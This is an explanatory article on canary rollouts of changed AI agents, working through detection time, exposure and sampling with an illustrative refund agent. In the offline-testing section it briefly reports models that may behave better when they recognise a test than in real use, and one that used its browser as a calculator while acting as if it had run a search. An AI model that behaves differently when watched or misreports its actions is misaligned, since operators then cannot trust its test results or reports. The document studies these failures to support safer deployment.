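# Staged rollout of changes to AI agents: canary share, detection speed and exposure

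## How a changed agent reaches part of the traffic

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as look up records, send messages or move money. Companies change their agents often, and a change that looks harmless can make an agent do damage. A staged rollout limits that damage. The operator gives the changed version a small share of the live work, compares its results with those of the old version, and then increases the share or withdraws the change. Engineers call the small first stage a canary.

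A run is one task that the agent handles from start to finish, including all its tool calls. The candidate is the changed version of the agent being tested. The incumbent is the version that handles all other runs and takes over if the operator stops the candidate. The canary share, written f, is the fraction of live runs that goes to the candidate, and exposure is the number of runs the candidate has handled so far.

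This example assumes a support agent that can issue refunds and handles 100,000 runs a day. The incumbent does harm, such as refunding the wrong charge, in 0.1% of runs, or 100 a day. A bad candidate does harm in 0.5% of runs, which would be 500 a day if it served everyone. The label delay, L, is the time from an action to a usable report of whether it did harm. The response time, R, is the time from the alarm until the candidate receives no more runs. L and R together come to two days. These figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and don't come from a deployed agent.

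### Origin in web services

Canarying was routine in ordinary software long before anyone applied it to agents. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google did it. A rollout tool installs the change on a subset of a service, the canary, and has a central system compare it with a control population. The system fetches the same measurements for both populations, such as crash rate or the fraction of requests that fail, applies a statistical check to each pair, and returns FAIL if any check fails. It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms. When the paper was written, the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, and each evaluation needed at least five minutes of data.

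Five minutes can be enough to detect a crash. But when an agent refunds the wrong charge, the system records a successful request, so teams can use Google's rollout procedure for agents but can't expect to detect such faults as quickly.

### What can change

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six parts, each of which can change on its own. The proposal has so far been tested only in simulations.

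| Part | A possible change in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | A newer model replaces the old one |
| Prompt and policy text | A new sentence asks for quicker resolution of complaints |
| Memory | Notes from past cases carry over into new ones |
| Tools | The refund tool starts to accept partial amounts |
| Orchestration | A second model checks the amount before payment |
| Permissions and limits | The ceiling for refunds without human approval rises |

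The parts of an agent interact, so a small edit can have a large effect. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the support agents of Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before answering, even though it had not been instructed to. GPT-5 did not do this with the same prompt, so the team had to add an instruction. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), adding instructions to a prompt improved some behaviours and worsened others.

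Some changes to an agent are not made by its operator. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a model provider's new release is not a change event inside the company that uses the model, so ordinary change control does not catch it. An agent that accumulates notes in memory also drifts without a release. LinkedIn's support agent avoids this drift by admitting long-lived knowledge only as versioned and evaluated artifacts, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026). Its new prompts and retrieval settings go through offline checks and a staged rollout.

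### Why offline tests leave the question open

An offline test runs the candidate on stored or simulated tasks before any customer uses it. Such tests are useful. At Nubank, the versions of a card-delivery agent that failed fewer offline checks also earned higher customer satisfaction once live. But satisfaction is an average over all customers, so it may not reflect the few runs in a thousand that determine whether the refund agent is safe.

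An agent's score in simulated conversations depends a good deal on which language model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, across 375 support tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. The agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The simulated customers' most common fault was volunteering details before the agent had asked for them. This hardly affected the score, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A refund agent tested this way may skip the call that identifies the charge.

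*Lost in Simulation* (2026), by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues, compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator, and simulation underestimated it on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent was GPT-4o, an older model, so the gaps may be a different size for current models.

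Replaying real traffic avoids part of this trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, had the candidate write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. Their forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rate they measured after release. That is respectable for a forecast but too coarse here, because the gap between the incumbent and the bad candidate in the refund example is a factor of five. In one much larger miss, they predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but the measured figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and production environments, which engineering may well reduce.

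In the same work, a detector model classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, so a candidate that can also tell the two apart may behave better in tests than in real use. The detector classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones. Sample size is harder to fix, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of one million.

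If a candidate agent's tool calls reach live systems, testing it can cause the damage the test was meant to predict. The alternative is to simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues did this with another model, which had access to the original run, the matching code and a store of past tool responses. A judge model then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But these runs were coding work by OpenAI's own staff. A payment provider's records are harder to copy into a test environment than a code repository, so there is no reason to assume that simulated refunds would be as realistic.

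*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as the final benchmark because users, tools and habits keep changing, and no recorded workload fully matches them, even when it is replayed accurately.

### One rollout from start to finish

The operator first freezes the candidate. Lonkar's reason is that if the candidate changes during the trial, the operator is no longer observing the version that passed the offline tests. For an agent, this means keeping the memory and the provider's model version unchanged, as well as the prompt and the code.

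Next, a router sends a share of new runs, say 1% chosen at random, to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that agents in its research product might be anywhere in a long task when an update arrived. To avoid breaking runs in progress, it kept the old and new versions running side by side and gradually shifted traffic from one to the other.

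The third step is the comparison, which needs a control group of incumbent runs from the same period. Comparing this week's candidate with last week's incumbent is unreliable. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide drawn from conventional web services, identifies time as one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, a before-and-after comparison would set weekend customers against weekday ones. The two versions also need separate counts. In the guide's example, a canary with 5% of traffic fails 20% of requests, but the error rate of the whole service reaches only 1%. The refund agent's problem would be even harder to see in the total. At f = 1%, a bad candidate raises the overall rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.104%, or from 100 harmful runs a day to 104, which nobody watching the total would notice. Counted separately, the candidate does harm in about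 five of its 1,000 daily runs, where the incumbent would do harm in one. Agents also vary from run to run on identical inputs, so a difference that small can be chance on any single day.

Finally, the operator raises the share, holds it, or rolls back by returning all traffic to the incumbent. Lonkar proposes setting the criteria for this decision, and naming who has the authority to stop the trial, before the trial starts.

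Nubank follows this outline, starting new versions at 1–5% of traffic while the team watches the self-service rate (the fraction of customers who need no human), a satisfaction score, the rate of escalation to staff, and the error rate. Each variant of its card-delivery agent launched at 1% of traffic and then expanded. Later variants could order a replacement card themselves, so the rollout tested an agent that takes actions. The agent scored 37 percentage points higher than earlier variants on satisfaction and 29 points higher on self-service. These gains measure the benefit of the resulting agents, not how much harm the 1% stage prevented, and none of the four metrics directly counts cards sent in error. Even operational accounts of this kind are scarce. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations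 were common but evidence from sustained operation was limited.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the changed agent for 24–48 hours while monitoring latency, errors and user feedback. That may be enough for changes that affect only wording. But if customers take longer than that to discover a wrong refund, the monitoring period will end before they can report it.

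### Shadow runs and A/B tests

In a shadow run, the changed agent receives a copy of real inputs, but the system does not carry out its actions, and the customer sees only the current agent's reply. Google's guide calls the equivalent in ordinary software "traffic teeing". Customers are not harmed as long as the block on actions holds. In its discussion of artificial test traffic, the guide warns that a billing system could start charging real cards.

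A shadow run gives good evidence about the candidate's first decision, but the evidence gets poorer with every later step. Suppose the candidate decides to refund a charge and the incumbent asks for a receipt. The customer answers the incumbent, so the candidate's conversation has no real continuation, and its next step depends on a guess about what the refund tool would have returned. Lonkar considers a traffic split sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises, and suggests a shadow run or human approval of each action for agents that modify records. That is sound as a first stage, but it cannot fully replace live exposure, because the consequences of an action appear only after someone has carried it out.

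An A/B test also splits live traffic at random, and Google's guide describes canarying as effectively an A/B process. But an A/B test measures whether the new version is better and by how much, so it usually needs a large share of traffic and runs until the estimate is precise. A canary checks for signs that the new version is worse and stops when they are strong enough. Nubank's variants served first as canaries and then, as their share grew, as A/B tests. A good A/B result cannot replace a canary, because a candidate for the refund agent that pays invalid claims may well please customers and so do well in the test.

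### What rollback leaves in place

A mutating action, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message, changes something outside the agent, and the change remains after the version that made it is replaced. A chatbot's bad answer, by contrast, can usually be replaced with a better one. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes the request an agent sends from the committed mutation, which is the durable change on the remote service. If a connection drops and the agent retries because it received no response, it may pay a customer twice, and an evaluation that checks only its final message will miss the error. Nubank designs its action tools so that repeating a call has no further effect.

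Other wrong actions leave no technical trace. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund charge C2 only if C2 is an eligible duplicate, but looks up charge C1 instead, whose values happen to match. The refund goes through, and company policy may permit it. Whether it did harm depends on facts about C2 that the agent never checked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude judged 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents to be irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. The figure is a weak guide to any particular agent because Claude judged each call on its own, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and long jobs with many calls weigh more heavily in the sample. An agent whose work often ends in a payment will have a much higher proportion of irreversible actions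 per run.

Lonkar notes that rollback restores the configuration but does not reverse what the candidate did outside it. Reversing that takes a separate compensating action, such as recalling the payment. Suppose the operator of the refund agent gave the bad candidate all the traffic and stopped it on the first report of harm. The candidate would still handle 200,000 runs over the two days of L and R, about 1,000 of them harmful. With f at 1%, it would handle 2,000 runs, about ten of them harmful. A sensible operator would wait for more than one report, because the incumbent also does harm, and the candidate would produce more harmful runs during that wait.

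## How the canary share sets detection time and exposure

The canary share determines how many days the operator needs to gather enough evidence against a bad candidate, and how many customers the candidate deals with in the meantime. A simple model estimates both, using the illustrative figures already assumed for the refund agent: 100,000 runs a day, harm in 0.1% of the incumbent's runs and 0.5% of a bad candidate's, and two days for L and R together.

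Let N be the number of runs the whole service handles in a day, so that the candidate handles fN. The evidence requirement, n*, is the average number of candidate runs a test needs before it signals a given increase in harm. The candidate takes n*/(fN) days to handle that many. The report on the last of those runs arrives L days later and sets off the alarm, and the candidate receives its final run R days after that. The time from the start of the rollout to the end of the candidate's traffic is therefore

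T = n*/(fN) + L + R

The candidate handles fN runs on each of those days, which makes its exposure

E = fN × T = n* + fN(L + R)

A smaller share reduces fN(L + R), the number of runs that the candidate handles during the delays, but it can't reduce n*, because the test needs the same number of runs however slowly they arrive. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, Uber, 2019) reports that slow and fast schedules used similar sample sizes before detection in trials on ordinary software.

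The two parts of E are equal when f = n*/(N(L + R)). Well above that share, exposure grows almost in proportion to f, so reducing the share exposes many fewer runs and adds little time. Reducing it further when it is already well below that point mostly makes the rollout longer.

### How many runs a test needs

A good approximation for the evidence requirement is

n* ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(p1, p0)

Here p0 is the incumbent's rate of harm and p1 is the increased rate that the operator wants to detect. The symbol α stands for the highest acceptable probability that the test will ever raise an alarm about a candidate that is no more harmful than the incumbent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average run provides that the harm rate is p1 rather than p0. For a harm that either happens in a run or doesn't, it is

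KL(p1, p0) = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

With p1 = 0.005 and p0 = 0.001, this comes to about 0.00406. At α = 0.01, ln(1/α) is 4.61, so n* is about 1,140 runs.

The formula comes from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, which keeps a running score for the candidate. Each harmful run adds ln(0.005/0.001), or 1.61, because it is five times as likely under the bad rate. Each harmless run subtracts 0.004, because it is slightly less likely under the bad rate. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.61. A bad candidate's score rises by 0.00406 per run on average, so n* is 4.61 divided by 0.00406. The fourth harmful run sets off the alarm if it comes within the first 460 runs. Otherwise the fifth does if it comes within the first 862, or the sixth within the first 1,265, and so on.

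No other test would need far fewer runs than Wald's. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) proved in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that ln(1/α)/KL is a lower limit on the average number of runs for every test that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α and is certain to catch a bad candidate eventually. Wald's test approaches this limit as α shrinks. At α = 0.01 its average is a little above the limit because the score rises in jumps and overshoots the threshold, so the average in the refund example is nearer 1,250 runs than 1,140.

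An average is also a poor guide to any single rollout. A bad refund agent has only about a 55% chance of setting off the alarm by its 1,140th run. The operator needs about 2,500 runs, or 2.2 times n*, for a 90% chance of an alarm. Zhao and colleagues found almost the same multiple for a related test by fitting a curve to simulations of ordinary software rollouts.

The size of the increase affects n* much more than α does. If the operator tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 good candidates rather than one in 100, n* rises only to about 1,700. But if the bad candidate does harm in 0.2% of runs instead of 0.5%, n* rises to about 11,900. A moderate fault can therefore do harm in more runs during a canary than a severe one. At a 1% share, the 0.2% candidate would stay in service for almost 14 days and do harm in about 28 runs before the operator stopped it, compared with about 16 runs for the 0.5%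 candidate.

Several assumptions make 1,140 optimistic. Wald's test requires a value for p1 in advance, and a test that has to work for any increase, however small, needs more runs. The calculation treats p0 as known. That is reasonable at a 1% share, where the control group can supply up to 99,000 runs a day, but less so when the candidate has half the traffic. The calculation also assumes that every harmful run produces a report, and an imperfect detector would raise n*. Finally, Agrawal and colleagues assume independent observations, but a refund agent that misreads one shop's receipts will fail on every customer of that shop. If harmful runs typically came in threes from a shared cause, the operator would need roughly three times as many runs for the same evidence.

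### Three shares compared

The table applies the two formulas to the refund agent, again with illustrative numbers. The last column counts all of the bad candidate's harmful runs. The incumbent would have caused about a fifth of them anyway.

| Canary share, f | Candidate runs a day | Days until the candidate's traffic ends, T | Exposure in runs, E | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 13.4 | 1,340 | 7 |
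| 1% | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3,140 | 16 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2.1 | 21,100 | 106 |

Reducing the canary share from 10% to 1% delays detection by one day and avoids 90 harmful runs, which is well worth the delay. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% adds ten more days and avoids nine harmful runs. The two parts of E are equal at a share near 0.57%, where the operator stops the candidate after four days and about 11 harmful runs.

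Google's guide to canarying ordinary software uses a simpler model, in which damage is proportional to the traffic exposed. The model assumes that detection and rollback take about the same time with or without a canary. This is nearly true for a crash that hits a fifth of all requests, because n* is tiny. For the refund agent, the model overstates the benefit of very small shares. If the bad candidate served everyone, it would handle about 201,000 runs before the operator stopped it. A 1% canary cuts that by a factor of 64 rather than 100, and a 0.1% canary by a factor of 150 rather than 1,000. The guide says its model has clear flaws and recommends it as a starting point.

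The canary share also determines which improvement reduces exposure more. At a 10% share, halving the two-day reporting delay would avoid 10,000 candidate runs, while a test that needed half as much evidence would avoid about 570. At 0.1%, halving the delay would avoid only 100 runs, while the better test would still avoid about 570.

How quickly a given canary share detects a problem depends on the service's traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a canary share of 5–10% for 24–48 hours, which would give the refund agent its 1,140 runs within about three to five and a half hours. A 1% share would take 27 hours, still inside the longer window, with a fifth to a tenth of the exposure. For a service with only 1,000 runs a day, the same advice would yield between 50 and 200 candidate runs, in which the bad candidate would do harm at most once on average. That service would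 have to give the candidate half its traffic for more than two days to reach n*, not counting any label delay.

### The cost of delaying a good candidate

The smallest canary share always minimizes harm. But most candidates are improvements, and while a good one is held at 0.1%, nearly all customers go without it. To weigh this loss against the harm, the operator has to express both in the same unit, such as money. The values below are again illustrative.

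| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Probability, judged beforehand, that the candidate is bad | 10% |
| c | Cost of one extra harmful run, including its repair | $100 |
| p1 − p0 | Extra rate of harm from a bad candidate | 0.4% |
| v | Value lost for each day that a good candidate doesn't serve everyone | $400 |
| m | Runs the candidate must complete without an alarm before it takes all the traffic | 2,500 |

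If the candidate is bad, it does extra harm in a fraction p1 − p0 of its E runs. If it is good, its release waits until it has handled m runs and the reports on them have arrived. The two expected costs are

Harm: b × c × (p1 − p0) × [n* + fN(L + R)]

Delay: (1 − b) × v × [m/(fN) + L]

One part of the harm cost grows in proportion to f, and one part of the delay cost shrinks in proportion to 1/f. Nothing else depends on the share. The sum of two such parts is smallest where they are equal, which gives a square-root rule for the best share:

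f = (1/N) × √[ (1 − b) v m / ( b c (p1 − p0)(L + R) ) ]

For the refund agent, the numerator under the square root is 0.9 × 400 × 2,500 = 900,000, and the denominator is 0.1 × 100 × 0.004 × 2 = 0.08. The square root is about 3,350 candidate runs a day, or 3.4% of traffic. At that share, the delay and harm costs that depend on f are $268 each, or about $540 together. At 1% they would total $980, nearly all from delay, and at 10% they would total $890, nearly all from harm.

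The operator has to guess most of these inputs, especially b. Because the rule takes a square root, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the share by only a factor of two, and a share that is half or double the best one raises the costs that depend on it by only 25%. An operator can therefore use the rule to decide whether to start near 0.3%, 3% or 30%, but there is no point in using it to choose between 3% and 4%.

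Larger services should usually start with smaller percentages. If v grows in proportion to traffic, because each run gains a little from the better agent, the best share is inversely proportional to the square root of N. A service with 10 million runs a day and otherwise the same figures should start at about 0.34%.

More expensive harm also calls for a smaller share. Suppose each wrong refund cost $10,000 to put right. The best share would again be about 0.34%, this time because c is 100 times as large, and a good candidate would need more than a week to complete its 2,500 runs. The first n* runs would still carry an expected harm cost of about $4,500, whatever the share. If the improvement isn't worth that much, the operator shouldn't test this action on live customers, or should at least have a person approve each refund.

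The rule counts every harmful run equally, although with a small share, detection can come after the deadline for recalling a payment, which makes the harm worse. It also ignores the benefit of a good candidate to canary customers, which is negligible at a 1% share but not at 40%. Finally, it leaves out the bad candidates that pass without an alarm. With m = 2,500, about one in ten does, and it then causes 400 extra harmful runs a day once it serves everyone. In the model, that risk depends on m and not on the share, so the operator has to address it separately.

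In practice, the release schedule may determine the canary share. Google's guide says that a team releasing ordinary software every day can't run a week-long canary, and it strongly advises against running several canaries at once. If the refund agent's operator releases weekly, the two-day reporting delay leaves five days for 2,500 canary runs, so the share must be at least 0.5%. If it releases daily, the canary couldn't finish before the next release at any share unless the reports came faster.

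### Harm too rare to count

The model works when a bad candidate does harm often enough for the test to count cases. If both harm rates in the refund example were ten times lower, n* would be about 11,400. If harm is rarer still, the canary will most likely end with no cases, and the operator has to decide how strongly that suggests the candidate is safe.

If each run does harm with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n clean runs, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" is a good approximation for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

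Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs. The refund agent would need 300 days to complete them at a 1% share, and 30 days at 10%. If the operator instead released the candidate after 3,140 clean runs, the rule would exclude only rates above roughly 0.1%. A harm that never appeared in the canary could then still occur up to 96 times a day at full traffic. Requiring 300,000 clean runs would also reject many good candidates. A candidate that does harm once in a million runs has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 300,000.

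Misbehaviour at such rates occurs in live use. Williams and colleagues measured browser misuse in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 cases per 100,000, or about one in 2,840 runs. They committed to detecting new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate requires 100,000 runs with no misbehaviour.

Some companies let an agent act without approval once staff have approved, say, ten of its actions in a row. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, applied the exact form of the rule to this practice. They work for Pheo, which makes a permission gate for agents, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Ten approvals in a row can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. Excluding a rate of 5% takes 59 approvals in a row, and excluding 0.5% takes 598. If every rejection restarts the count, staff must review an average of 392 actions before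 an agent that fails 5% of the time reaches 59 approvals in a row.

Taneja and Weber also explain why even these numbers are too low. An agent's repeated actions on the same resource tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than independent trials. If a person approves each action, the clean record partly measures how well that person catches mistakes. A canary in which staff approve every refund has the same weakness, because it shows how the candidate performs under review, while the operator wants to know how it will perform without review.

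The rule of three applies to a harm that the operator has thought of and can look for. Bounding the chance of a failure that nobody has thought of takes much more evidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studied this with about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had identified failures and grouped them into 538 kinds. The researchers drew sessions at random and tracked an upper limit on the probability that the next one would contain a kind of failure not yet seen. Bringing that limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, whereas 29 clean runs would be enough to exclude a 10% rate of one known failure. The difference is so large because new kinds of failure kept appearing, and each one raised the limit.

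Those 3,045 sessions all needed a reliable label. When Li and colleagues used a cheap automatic labeller for most sessions and checked only a sample, the test needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. In a 1% canary of the refund agent, this method would take nine days instead of three, with three times the exposure. For an agent that moves money, reliably labelling every session is probably the better choice.

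Tests can measure how likely a model is to misbehave on an input, as well as whether it does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated this likelihood for each input, either from the model's own output probabilities or by sampling many answers. It then used the riskiest inputs in a small set to predict the risk from the riskiest in a much larger one. When it used 900 inputs to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The models were from the Claude 3 generation, and a factor of ten is a wide margin. Still, the rule of three alone can't rule out failure rates below 1 in 300 from a sample of 900. An operator can't ask a live agent to issue the same refund a thousand times, so this method belongs in offline tests, where it can show which inputs to watch during the canary.

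### Harm that needs time or a large share

Extra traffic gives the operator more runs, but it doesn't shorten the wait for harm that develops only after the candidate has been in use for a while. For example, an agent may set up a monthly credit wrongly, so that the error repeats with each statement, or it may fill its memory with notes that slowly distort its decisions. This is separate from label delay, such as when a customer disputes a refund after a month, which the model already includes in L. Over three days, a 10% share produces ten times as many cases as a 1% share, but no case at either share is more than three days old.

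*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising clinical studies, advises anyone who finds a report of zero harms to ask how many patients the study followed and for how long. Duration matters for a canary too, so an operator who suspects slow harm can use a small share for a long time. At 0.1% for 30 days, the refund agent's candidate handles 3,000 runs, the same as at 1% for three days, but the operator also sees what happens after the first monthly statement.

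Freezing the candidate, as Lonkar requires, makes slow harm harder to see. The formula for n* depends on the freeze because it assumes a constant rate of harm. But if the operator freezes the memory for the canary and lets it grow again after release, the canary will provide no evidence about the effects of that growth.

Long tasks also set a minimum canary duration. For ordinary software that processes work in batches, Google's guide advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If an agent spends three days on each case, it won't have finished any by the second day, however large the canary share. Any harm in the last steps will appear later still, so the operator should add the length of a run to L and R when calculating T.

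Some harm appears only when the candidate has much of the traffic. Suppose the new refund agent makes twice as many calls to the payment system as the old one. At a 1% share, the total load rises by 1%, which nobody will notice. At full traffic it doubles, and the payment system may start to time out. Agents that retry may then pay customers twice. Fraud can work in a similar way. A weakness may never become known while only one customer in a hundred can reach it, but it is worth sharing once every customer can. n* does not help in either case, because the rate of harm at a 1% share really is low, and a test that finds no increase there is correct.

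Google's guide reports that performance defects in ordinary software typically show only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will miss them even if its share is adequate. It also warns that the canary and the control usually depend on the same databases and networks. If the candidate overloads the payment system, the incumbent's refunds will fail too, and comparing the two versions will show little difference. The guide therefore recommends also checking fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

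Some harm appears only at higher shares. The operator can find it only by raising the share in stages and treating each stage as a new test, because a clean result at 1% is no evidence about an effect that begins at 50%. The later stages expose many runs if reports are slow. With half of the traffic and two days of delay, the refund agent's candidate handles 100,000 runs between the first sign of trouble and its withdrawal. Overload usually shows in error rates within minutes, and if the operator could detect it and withdraw the candidate within an hour, the candidate would handle about 2,100 runs. Fraud has no such early signal, because a successful false claim looks like any other refund until somebody investigates it.

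## Choosing which runs and which actions the candidate gets

The canary share sets how many runs the candidate handles, but the operator must also choose which ones. Depending on the choice, the same 1% share can expose ten people to the candidate or several hundred. The candidate may never handle a run for the kind of customer it would harm, or it may damage records that the control group also uses. The operator also decides what the candidate can do in each run, such as how much money it can pay out without approval.

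### Runs, sessions, users and organisations

The smallest sensible unit to assign to either version of an agent is a whole run. Ordinary web services can split traffic request by request, but an agent sends many requests to its model within a single run. If a router split those requests between the two versions, the candidate might look up a charge and the incumbent might then refund it. The larger units are the session (several runs in one sitting), the user and the organisation.

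If the router makes a fresh random choice for every run, a user who makes m runs meets the candidate at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 1% and m = 50, this is about 39%. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when a routing error in a minority of requests affected about 30% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent.

In another example with invented figures, an assistant edits files for 1,000 people at ten firms of equal size. Each person gives it 50 tasks during the rollout, in ten sessions of five. The table uses a share of 1%, or the closest share the unit allows.

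| Unit of assignment | People who meet the candidate | Candidate runs | Candidate runs per exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 395 | 500 | 1.3 |
| Session | 96 | 500 | 5.2 |
| User | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Organisation | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |

With only ten firms, assignment by organisation means the smallest possible canary is one firm, which is a 10% share.

Assigning the candidate by user exposes far fewer people than assigning it by run, but it may not reduce the number harmed by much. If a bad candidate does harm at random in 0.5% of its runs, 500 runs will include 2.5 harmful ones on average under either method, and those will hurt two or three people.

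The choice matters more when a fault depends on the person. Suppose the candidate damages any files stored on a shared drive, and 20 of the 1,000 people keep theirs there. With assignment by run, the candidate damages files in about ten runs, spread over about eight people, and the operator is almost certain to hear of it. With assignment by user, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten chosen people uses a shared drive, in which case the canary ends without revealing the fault. If one of them does use one, that person may have files damaged 50 times. Because runs from the same person are correlated, 500 runs from ten people also provide less evidence than 500 from hundreds, and the operator's test has to allow for that.

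There are still good reasons to assign by user. If the agent keeps notes about each user, and a user alternates between versions, the notes will carry the candidate's mistakes into the incumbent's runs. The user may also get a refund from one version and a refusal from the other. Some harm shows up only when a user complains about several weeks of service. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), a guide to experiments on ordinary software, explains that the unit of assignment can't be finer than the unit of measurement, because each measurement would then mix both versions. An operator that counts complaints per user therefore has to assign by user.

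*Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), also about ordinary software, notes that experiments on enterprise products usually have to assign a whole account or contract, because its users must all have the same features. When a service can't recognise returning users at all, the paper says the usual unit is a single request or page view. *AgentX* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, runs experiments on its recommendation software by assigning people by user ID when they are logged in and by device ID when they aren't. Someone who switches devices without logging in can therefore get both versions.

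Assignment by user also has to stay consistent when the candidate's share changes. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) requires that users keep their version when they return and when an experiment takes in more people. A common way to do this is to turn each user ID into a number between 0 and 9,999 with a hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. At 1%, users numbered below 100 get the candidate. At 5%, everyone below 500 does, including the original group. The paper also requires assignments to be independent between experiments, so the operator of a canary should change the scrambling for every rollout. Otherwise, the same 1% of customers will be the first to get every bad candidate.

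Assigning runs by customer is better for the refund agent. Few customers will contact it more than once or twice during a three-day canary, so this method loses little evidence. It would lose much more for a coding assistant whose users each start dozens of runs a day.

### Canaries that miss the customers at risk

Employees are convenient first users because they report faults quickly and the company can easily correct any mistakes that affect them. But they know the product, describe their problems clearly and have little reason to attempt fraud. Volunteers also differ from other customers, and customers with small accounts rarely ask for large refunds. A canary with no faults in one of these groups is good evidence about that group but weak evidence about other users, however many runs it includes.

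An unrepresentative canary can also hide harm if the operator compares it with the whole service. Suppose the incumbent does harm in 0.1% of runs overall but in only 0.02% of runs for customers with small accounts. If the canary contains only small accounts, a candidate that raises their rate fivefold, to 0.1%, will look as safe as the incumbent does overall. The operator can avoid this by drawing the control group from the same customers as the canary. If those customers are volunteers, for example, half can get the candidate and half the incumbent, though the result will still apply only to volunteers.

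A random canary includes every kind of customer, but it may include too few of the kind that matters. Let g be the share of all runs that come from one segment, such as customers who paid in a foreign currency, and suppose the candidate is bad only there. To gather n* candidate runs from that segment, the canary needs about

n*/g

candidate runs in total. For the refund agent, n* is about 1,140. If foreign-currency customers make up 2% of runs, the canary needs 57,000 runs, which takes 57 days at a 1% share.

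That requirement applies when the operator watches the segment separately. Watching only the total requires far more runs. Across all customers, the candidate's rate of harm would rise from 0.1% to 0.108%, and the same formula for n* then gives about 1.5 million runs, or four years at a 1% share. Watching many segments creates more opportunities for a false alarm, but correcting for this increases the required runs only modestly. If the operator divides its 1% false-alarm probability equally among 20 segments, n* rises from about 1,140 to about 1,870 in each.

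An operator can learn about a small segment faster by giving it a larger canary share than everyone else. The foreign-currency customers make 2,000 runs a day. At a 25% share, the candidate handles 500 of these a day and reaches n* in 2.3 days. With the two days of label delay and response time, it serves the segment for just over four days and does harm in about 11 runs. At a 1% share, it would do harm in about six runs, but the fault would stay in service for almost two months. If the harm is serious or the customers in the segment are vulnerable, the operator may reasonably prefer to keep the segment out of the canary and have staff check the actions the candidate proposes there.

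Sampling one segment more heavily distorts the overall average unless the operator corrects for it. In this example, foreign-currency customers supply about a third of the candidate's runs but only 2% of the service's traffic. The candidate's raw rate of harm would be 0.235%, but the rate would be only 0.108% if it served everyone. The operator can get the correct figure by multiplying each segment's rate by its share of the service's traffic and adding the results.

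None of this helps with a segment the operator hasn't thought to define. Only random assignment across all customers protects such a segment, so a sensible design keeps a small random canary running alongside the heavier samples.

### When both versions share records

A comparison between two versions assumes that neither affects the other's results. Chatbots that only answer questions mostly satisfy this assumption, but agents that write to the same database, stock list or code repository often don't. For example, the candidate may mistakenly mark an order as refunded. When the customer asks for the refund they are owed, the incumbent reads the record and refuses, so the candidate's mistake counts against the incumbent.

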